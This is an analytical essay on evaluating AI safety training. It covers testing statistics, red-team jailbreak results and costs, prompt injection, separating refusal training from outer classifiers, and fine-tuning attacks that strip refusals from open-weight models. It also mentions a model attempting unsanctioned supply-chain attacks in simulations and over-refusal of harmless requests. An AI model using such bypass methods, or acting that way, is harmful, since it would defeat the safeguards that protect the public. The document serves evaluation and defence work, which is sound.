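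There is good evidence that apparently separate safeguards fail together. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that produced 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Test designers on different teams may likewise overlook the same kind of attack.

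Test results reveal such dependence slowly. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours, but they actually do so once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. A reviewer would do better to ask whether a model could pass every test in the plan with the same trick. For example, a model that recognises tests might pass both red-teaming and a capability evaluation.

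Retesting is harmless if everyone sees all the results. After two failures and a pass, the chance that the model is sound is 2%, but a reviewer who is told only about the pass will put it at 83%. A reviewer who knows that the developer could try up to three times, but not how many tries there were, should put it at 70%. The plan can allow for retests by making each try harder to pass. For three tries to let through 30% of unsound models in total, each try must let through only about 11%.

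All this assumes that the model stays the same between attempts. If the developer retrains it after a failure, the next test is of a different model, and the earlier clean trials are much weaker evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bug fix may likewise introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except running the new version for a long time without failure.

### Four kinds of pass threshold

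A limit on the failure rate, such as "complies with at most 0.1% of harmful requests", can be used to estimate how many failures to expect from users who behave like the testers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests, and presents the result as a first approximation that leaves out adaptive and adversarial use. The plan also has to define failure. One model in that paper produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, so the gap between their failure rates depends on whether gibberish counts as failure.

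A threshold can instead set the minimum resources a successful attack must require, for example that no team with $50,000 and a month can succeed. A pass supports a claim about attackers with no more money, time or skill than the testers had. To estimate the risk, the reviewer also needs to estimate how many better-equipped attackers exist. The claim goes out of date as attacks come to require less money, time or skill, and it stops being true once a well-funded attacker publishes a working method that others can use.

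An ability threshold requires the model to score below a danger level even when it performs as well as it can. This supports the broadest claim of the four, because a model that cannot help with a weapon is harmless in that respect even if someone steals it and removes its refusals. The claim holds only if the test measured the model's full ability, the danger level is set correctly, and users cannot get the missing ability from another tool. A pass counts toward credit for safety training if the training removed the ability, but if the model never had the ability, the pass lowers the estimate of inherent risk instead.

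The last kind requires that a model be no worse than its predecessor. It supports only a relative claim, and it takes a lot of data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. In a small test, "no significant difference" may mean only that the test was too small to detect one. Small increases also compound. If each model is allowed a failure rate 10% higher than the last, the rate can nearly double in seven generations. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that "no worse" is often ambiguous, since a new alarm system may miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alarms. Similarly, a new AI model that refuses as often as the old one but knows more chemistry is arguably worse.

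### False passes, false failures and safety margins

Butler and Finelli use the quality-control terms "consumer's risk" for the chance of accepting a bad system and "producer's risk" for the chance of rejecting a good one. In the worked example, these are 30% and 5%. Requiring a system to pass three independent tests cuts the consumer's risk to 2.7% but raises the producer's risk to 14%.

If a wrong release is L times as bad as a needless delay, Kaur's rule is to release only when the odds that the model is unsound are at most 1 to L. In the example, those odds are 1 to 4.75 after one pass and about 1 to 48 after three independent passes. A regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay should refuse in both cases.

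A rule that allows no failures often rejects good models. If the test requires 3,000 trials without a failure, a model with a true failure rate of 0.02%, one fifth of the limit, will fail it 45% of the time. If the testers instead run about 7,750 trials and allow up to three failures, this model will pass 93% of the time, and a pass supports the same bound with the same confidence. The plan has to state how many failures are allowed, because an acceptance rule chosen after the results are in needs its own calculation, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note.

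Engineers usually deal with leftover doubt by adding a margin. They test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it is safe under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this works because stress on a bridge is easy to measure and the bridge responds to it smoothly, while software normally lacks both properties. For AI models, the natural measure of stress is the attacker budget. Testing with ten times the expected number of tries gives some protection against persistence, but much less against a different kind of attack.

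### Failures too rare to test for

Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for some time without failing, and an observer has no other information about it, there is an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. An observer who sees a system run for a thousand hours without failing therefore can't conclude that it will typically last a million hours, unless they essentially believed that before the test.

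Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA in the same period, calculated how long testing would take to produce one failure in an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected time is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

AI models are easier to test in bulk, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But the developer would need three billion independent, realistic trials without a failure to show that a catastrophic answer comes up less than once in a billion requests, and something would have to grade them all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after two decades of faster computers. They found that in ordinary software too, once it is easy to run many tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the judge of right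 answers can be trusted. An automatic grader that overlooks one type of harmful answer will record no failures of that type, however many trials it grades. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

According to the 1993 paper, the British nuclear industry's guidelines never allowed anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety systems. A reviewer could similarly cap the credit given for safety training.

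### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

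Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so researchers tried a method that needs fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. Reviewers would need access to the model's internals to do this. The estimates were also fragile, since innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

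In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use a small set of test prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour and convert that probability, p, into a score, −log(−log p). The highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and use it to predict the highest score in the larger set. With 900 test prompts, their forecasts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

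That is impressive for such a small sample, and much better than assuming that a clean test means no risk. But the forecast only covers attackers who draw prompts from the same source as the testers and do not adapt. The largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. A factor of ten is also a wide margin of error when the pass threshold is a single number.

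In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the possible answers to one fixed prompt for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a harmful answer to that prompt, even when that chance is tiny. Because it is only a minimum, it can prove that a model fails a safety threshold but not that it meets one.

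### Can weaker evidence add up?

The usual reply to these limits is that no reviewer relies on a single test. A safety case is an argument that breaks a claim such as "release does not pose unacceptable risk" into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. If one line of argument has a flaw, another may make up for it.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, checked this reasoning with a mathematical model that combined failure-free testing with a formal proof that a program matches its specification. In a plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it had been. The same reduction would raise the 0.83 in the worked example to 0.94. But the two arguments can share a flaw, since a mistaken specification may also lead to a mistaken judge of the test results. They found cases in which an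 entirely favourable second argument lowered overall confidence, though they took no position on how often this happens in practice.

Confidence in a safety case also depends on its structure, because each additional component that must hold lowers confidence in the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of a case that a model could not assist cyberattacks. All seven components had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could reach this where the evidence was a judgement about future events, and thought that several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

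So the reply works for modest claims. Tests with different weaknesses can realistically raise confidence that a model is sound from 83% to 94% or even 98%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) expected combined evidence to certify only slightly higher reliability, which would be far too little to support one-in-a-billion claims.

A developer can also gather some of the evidence after release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars in which each stage of deployment goes only as far as existing evidence supports, and safe operation in one stage becomes evidence for the next. An AI developer could widen access to a model in the same way, as long as failures are visible and the early ones are survivable. This does not help with open weights, because anyone who downloads them has full access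 to the model immediately.

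## Red-team trials of trained models

The case for crediting safety training against misuse through an interface rests mainly on adversarial testing. Testers record how often they can get help the model was trained to refuse, or how much time and money they spend getting it.

### How testers attack a model

The simplest test is a fixed set of attack prompts. Testers send the same prompts to every model and count the refusals, so they can compare models and repeat the test on each new version. But testers using a fixed set can't adapt their attacks to the model's replies, and a developer who has the set can train the model to refuse those prompts.

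Adaptive attackers read each answer and adjust their next prompt, sometimes over many turns. They can be people or language models instructed to break other models. An automated attacker can run for as long as someone pays for the computing power. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that refused testers at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The testers then sent thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually explained how to make a lethal mixture at home.

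Human experts are slower and more expensive, but they can judge whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities.

Developers can also open a test to the public, sometimes with a bounty for each successful attack. This attracts a wider range of attackers than a company could hire. The programmer Simon Willison describes a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to make an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. The attackers used prompt injection, hiding instructions in emails the model read. Willison thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against relying on that training where one successful attack could do irreversible damage. The number of attempts also doesn't show how skilled the attackers were.

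Expert testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, describes these as recipes that keep producing accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a dangerous project would need. A single bad answer matters less because someone trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated help as problems arose.

### What a jailbreak costs

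FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity.

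Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, which is about 240 times the cost for Grok and possibly much more.

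All four developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A reviewer who had given them equal credit for that training before seeing test results would have been badly wrong about some of them.

The low prices are firmer evidence than the high ones, because a working attack proves that $58 is enough. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The $14,000 figure is less certain because it assumes a low-effort attacker who uses only this toolkit. On some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of the test. Even if $14,000 is accurate, an organised group could easily afford it, and the result would not meet the earlier example threshold that no team with $50,000 and a month can succeed.

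### How long experts need

AISI measures how long its testers need to jailbreak a model. According to Davies, that time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, and says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. In May 2026, The Star reported that the red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

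Seven hours is much better than ten minutes, but it is still only one working day. A real attacker may need longer than AISI's testers, who have practised for years, and may lose their account before succeeding, since OpenAI can suspend users who keep asking for prohibited help.

Jailbreak resistance varies widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In Davies's talk, it took five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A reviewer should therefore not grant credit for cybersecurity based on a good biology result. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work aimed at safety. A reviewer should therefore not expect the next model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is forecast to be more capable.

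### GPT-6 Astra and the held-out attacker

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests of the model without the finished product's filters. The table gives the share of fixed jailbreak prompts that each model refused.

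| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6 to 98.7% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8 to 99.5% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 92.5 to 96.8% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.9 to 99.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4 to 94.4% |

The comparison favours Astra because automated attackers wrote these prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. As OpenAI points out, those models were bound to do badly. Chang and colleagues found that jailbreaks often fail to transfer between models, so some of Astra's advantage may come from the prompts not having been developed against it.

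OpenAI also trained Astra against automated attackers, so a high score against those attackers alone might have meant that Astra had learned to recognise patterns in their prompts. Half the test prompts in each category therefore came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Results on that half show whether Astra's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI reports one combined score for both halves, so readers can't tell how the model did on each. A combined score of 91.5% on cybersecurity could mean 100% on prompts from the familiar attacker and only 83% on the rest. A reviewer should ask for the two scores separately.

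A second test used adaptive attackers that could respond to Astra's answers over several turns. None of them were used in training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those that were. Each attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which makes the result more useful to a reviewer than an average refusal rate. Astra did better than its predecessors, which OpenAI calls promising evidence that its resistance generalises. I would put more weight on this test than on the fixed prompts because the attackers could adapt to Astra. But they came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so the company that trained Astra was already familiar with them.

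A refusal rate of 91.5% does not justify a credit of 0.915. Refusals would remove 91.5% of the risk from these attacks if every attacker gave up after one refusal, but they might remove almost none if every attacker kept trying until something worked. The reviewer also has to estimate how persistent real attackers will be, which a jailbreak test cannot measure.

### Resistance lost in the next version

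OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praises the company for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

A refusal boundary is the line between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra to use a stricter boundary for accounts it considers risky, under which the model refuses most cybersecurity work that could help either attackers or defenders. A stricter boundary makes a model refuse more requests without necessarily making it harder to trick, so someone with a working jailbreak may still get past it.

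Models that refuse more harmful requests can also refuse more legitimate ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. OpenAI warns that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may arise partly because it tends to refuse legitimate requests too. A pass threshold for refusals therefore needs a limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass.

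A pass applies only to the version tested, so GPT-6's credit could not have carried over to GPT-6.2. The change to GPT-6.2's refusal boundary would also have required new tests.

### Separating training from outer safeguards

OpenAI runs several other defences around its models. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A second model checks flagged conversations against OpenAI's policies and blocks dangerous answers. For riskier uses, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

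A test of the finished product can be misleading evidence about a model's training. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that survived FAR.AI's attacks, yet without its outer safeguards it refused only 5.8% of OpenAI's high-risk biology jailbreaks. The results are not directly comparable, because the two tests used different attacks and OpenAI's were designed to beat earlier models. But the outer safeguards probably provided much of Sol's protection against FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes the main robustness improvements for GPT-5.6 as changes to the surrounding system and says the company invested further in the model itself for Astra. A reviewer who took FAR.AI's result as evidence for Sol's safety training would probably have credited the training with protection that came from the outer safeguards.

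The split matters because the safeguards protect against different threats. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Developers may also relax their safeguards for some customers. Under OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity professionals, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% under standard access. Someone who took over one of those accounts would face much weaker restrictions, so a reviewer should test that configuration and credit it separately.

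Testers can separate the two effects by running the same attacks on three versions of the model, like those in Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1. The numbers below are invented.

| Version | Model A: successful attacks out of 1,000 | Model B: successful attacks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training, no outer safeguards | 900 | 900 |
| Refusal training only | 90 | 600 |
| Refusal training and outer safeguards | 9 | 9 |

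Refusal training stopped 90% of the attacks that would have worked on model A but only a third of those that would have worked on model B, even though the finished products look equally safe. If someone stole the weights, model B would give harmful help far more often than model A, even before the thief tried to remove its refusals.

Testers need the last row too, because an attack that gets past the training may also get past the classifiers. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely. Testers can find out whether the separate training worked only by running a test with all the safeguards on.

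AISI sometimes separates the model from its safeguards in the same way. For its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers turned off the cybersecurity classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* provides a less informative comparison. It concerns attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning and use it to train a rival. Automated attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, a reviewer would need at least one more result, such as the new model with the old safeguards, to tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

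### A pass reflects only the attackers tried

One fair objection is that a red team reports only on the attacks it thought of. In OpenAI's tests of Astra with its safeguards on, for example, four private firms looked for jailbreaks, with feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. The two efforts may have counted success differently, but a reviewer who saw only the firms' results would have seen no qualifying jailbreaks.

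New attack techniques can also invalidate a model's earlier pass. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The usual reply is that testers should make a narrower claim that includes the attacker budget, such as that testers with a given level of access and skill spent $14,000 without finding a universal jailbreak. Another team can check this claim by spending the same amount and trying to find one. Nobody can check the broader claim that a model "resists jailbreaks", because the search for jailbreaks is never complete. The narrower claim also has to define success, as FAR.AI did with its three-quarters rule.

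Published results give these details unevenly.

| Test | Budget or effort reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | About $14,000, estimated | No universal jailbreak |
| AISI on the newest ChatGPT in May 2026 | About six hours | Testers obtained hacking tips |
| OpenAI's automated search on GPT-6 Astra | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work | New jailbreaks, followed by mitigations |
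| Four private firms on GPT-6 Astra | No hours or cost given | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria |

OpenAI's figure covers only the computing power used to run the model under test, not what the attackers used, so an outside team could not reproduce the budget from it.

The reply answers the objection that a pass is meaningless, but it does not address new kinds of attack. Testers who have more access than real attackers provide some margin of safety. If people who can read the model's reasoning and see which filter stopped them still fail, outsiders with the same budget and skill are less likely to succeed. A reviewer could also suspend the credit when someone publishes a new class of attack, and restore it only after the model passes a test that includes that class.

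## Experiments that try to undo safety training by fine-tuning

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, so they do not need a jailbreak.

### Why a little training can remove refusals

Refusal training mostly changes whether a model uses what it learned in pretraining to answer harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described such changes as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry, because fine-tuning it on a few examples of harmful requests with helpful answers can be enough to stop it from refusing.

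Other attackers edit the weights directly, and free software has made this easy. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Financial Times reporters used one such tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. He also says he stripped the guardrails from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

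Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which also counts as safety training. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, which should take more data and more training than removing a learned behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to attack through their inputs.

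### What a fine-tuning attack test has to state

A developer's statement that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little on its own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the best defences, they hold for only several hundred steps. (A step is one update of the weights, usually on a small batch of examples.)

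A test report should give the data, computing power and number of steps the testers used. It should also give the number of combinations of fine-tuning settings they tried, such as how far each step moves the weights, because an attack that fails with one combination may succeed with another.

Harm needs to be measured carefully. O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, on which random guessing scores 25%. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

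Testers also have to check that the attacked model is still useful, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its ability would be of little help to a criminal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack tuned only to maximise harmful answers cut one model's score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

The table gives these details for three experiments. Hossain and colleagues compared many open-weight models, and O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered training data. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI attacked the company's own gpt-oss before its release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

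| | Hossain and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,350 examples per fine-tuning attack | 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology | Public, internal and synthetic biology data; 264 hacking challenges |
| Computing power or steps | Up to 1,024 steps | About 10,000 steps; 17 hours on two GPUs | Assumed budget of seven figures in dollars |
| Settings tried | Up to 40 per model and attack | Four runs | Light tuning for removing refusals |
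| Measure of harm | Score from 0 to 1 for compliant, specific and convincing answers | Questions on weapons-related biology | Biology and hacking tests, compared with OpenAI's o3 |
| Usefulness | General test score may fall by at most 10% | General tests of the defended models | Science benchmark score held up |

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each. The worst-case harm score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a smaller trial, larger models did no better. After the same type of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.83.

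The most effective type of attack was training on harmful examples combined with jailbreak prompts, which ranked first on 14 of the 21 models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples alone was nearly as effective. Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised the harm scores, but by less, which is consistent with the loss of refusals that Lu and colleagues saw after benign preference training.

A low score after an attack can reflect a model's lack of ability rather than tamper resistance. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing, so it would be a mistake to credit safety training for the difference.

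Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. The table ranks the defences by how well they protected a model that remained useful. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 on average across the malicious attacks.

| Defence | What it does during training | Result after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks and trains the model to stay safe after them | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two models |
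| Booster | Reduces what an attacker gains from one step of harmful training | Within 0.04 of the undefended model |
| CRL | Groups harmful prompts together inside the model, to prevent detailed answers | Within 0.04 |
| RSN-Tune | Trains refusals into neurons that respond to harmful requests | Within 0.04 |
| SDD | Teaches irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, so that harmful training damages the whole model | Within 0.04 |
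| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable wording | 0.70 or more, with most general ability lost on the Llama models |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs selected layers while training them to be safe | 0.70 or more, with the same loss of ability |

Even the top-ranked defence, TAR, was of little value. A version released by its inventors had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but before any attack it scored only 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

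The ranking might be unfair to defences designed for weaker attackers, so the team tried a milder attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. With tuned settings, Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Neither of the two defences tuned this way brought the score below 0.82 against the full attack. So a defence may help against a customer who slips a few harmful examples into a large dataset, but do almost nothing against someone who controls the weights and the whole training run.

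### How much tampering filtered data can withstand

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a weaker filter used a second program to keep harmless documents that the word list would have discarded. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' general knowledge.

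The attackers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filters had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the other defences but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

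A filtered model could still answer a question if the attacker put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Circuit breaking, a later training technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked this attack. But when the attacker also fine-tuned the model, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

The first failure may be less serious than it looks because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right document can often read it without help. But experts are better than novices at finding and using documents, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that directly compared large models with and without the relevant knowledge on a complex real task when both had search tools.

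Ten thousand steps also takes little compute in absolute terms. Seventeen hours on two GPUs would cost about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Casper and colleagues say such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The data could be a bigger obstacle. The researchers who made the biology test and its companion datasets reported spending more than $200,000, and dangerous material may be harder to assemble than their fairly harmless substitute. Nobody has measured how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

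*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on filters. It describes Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, whose developers left out viruses that infect humans. After 50 steps of training on related viruses, which took under an hour on one GPU, the model could handle the type that the filter had removed. Perhaps it had already learned most of what it needed from the remaining biological data. Casper and colleagues think filters may work better when they remove a whole field than when they remove a niche topic within it. Since a filter's effectiveness depends so much on how the developer applies it, a reviewer shouldn't grant credit for one until someone has attacked the finished model.

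### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out what a well-funded attacker could do with it. They assumed the attacker had expertise, good training software and specialist data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. They then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and data from experts, and separately at hacking.

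The threshold was OpenAI's "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. That definition doesn't include a test score, so the team compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was no better than o3 at hacking, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

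OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also considered whether the release would advance what people could do with open models. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

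The decision gave no credit to refusal training, which had failed completely. It depended on the finding that gpt-oss was not too dangerous even without refusals, meaning that the inherent risk in the credit formula was acceptable. Data filtering also seems to have earned little credit. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in pretraining, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction.

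The test could have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among its limits, and they did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. The test also used o3 as a comparison, but how far o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold in biology is unknown. It may not have been far below, since OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only weeks earlier.

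In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a moving target, under its own framework and without outside oversight. The first objection is fair about the comparison with other open models because, as Wallace and colleagues warn, small increases in capability can add up over a series of releases. A fixed limit such as High should therefore be kept alongside the comparison. But OpenAI wrote that limit and decided for itself whether the model had reached it.

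### Whether later releases have changed the picture

Casper and colleagues wrote in their August 2026 review that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of fine-tuning attacks. They had checked the documents for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025.

At least two large American releases have followed. Meta launched Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because other people can modify open weights, and that it met the company's release criteria. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that the model's licence expressly allows users to fine-tune and modify it. Neither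 article mentions a fine-tuning attack test, but launch coverage could easily omit one. The Future of Life Institute's index, which ran to June 2026, mentioned no dangerous-capability tests without refusals for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, all of which have published weights.

On this evidence, gpt-oss is still the only clear example.

### When the test should count

For open-weight models, the fine-tuning test should always count, and testers should run it before release because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. People were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

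These experiments should also count when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data. The customer never receives the weights, and the company can screen the data, adjust the training and test the result. But Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that hide harmful training from such screening, some by mixing a small share of harmful examples into innocent data. Testers should attack through the service itself, with its screening on. They should also try fine-tuning on ordinary customer data, because a customer can weaken the model's refusals by accident.

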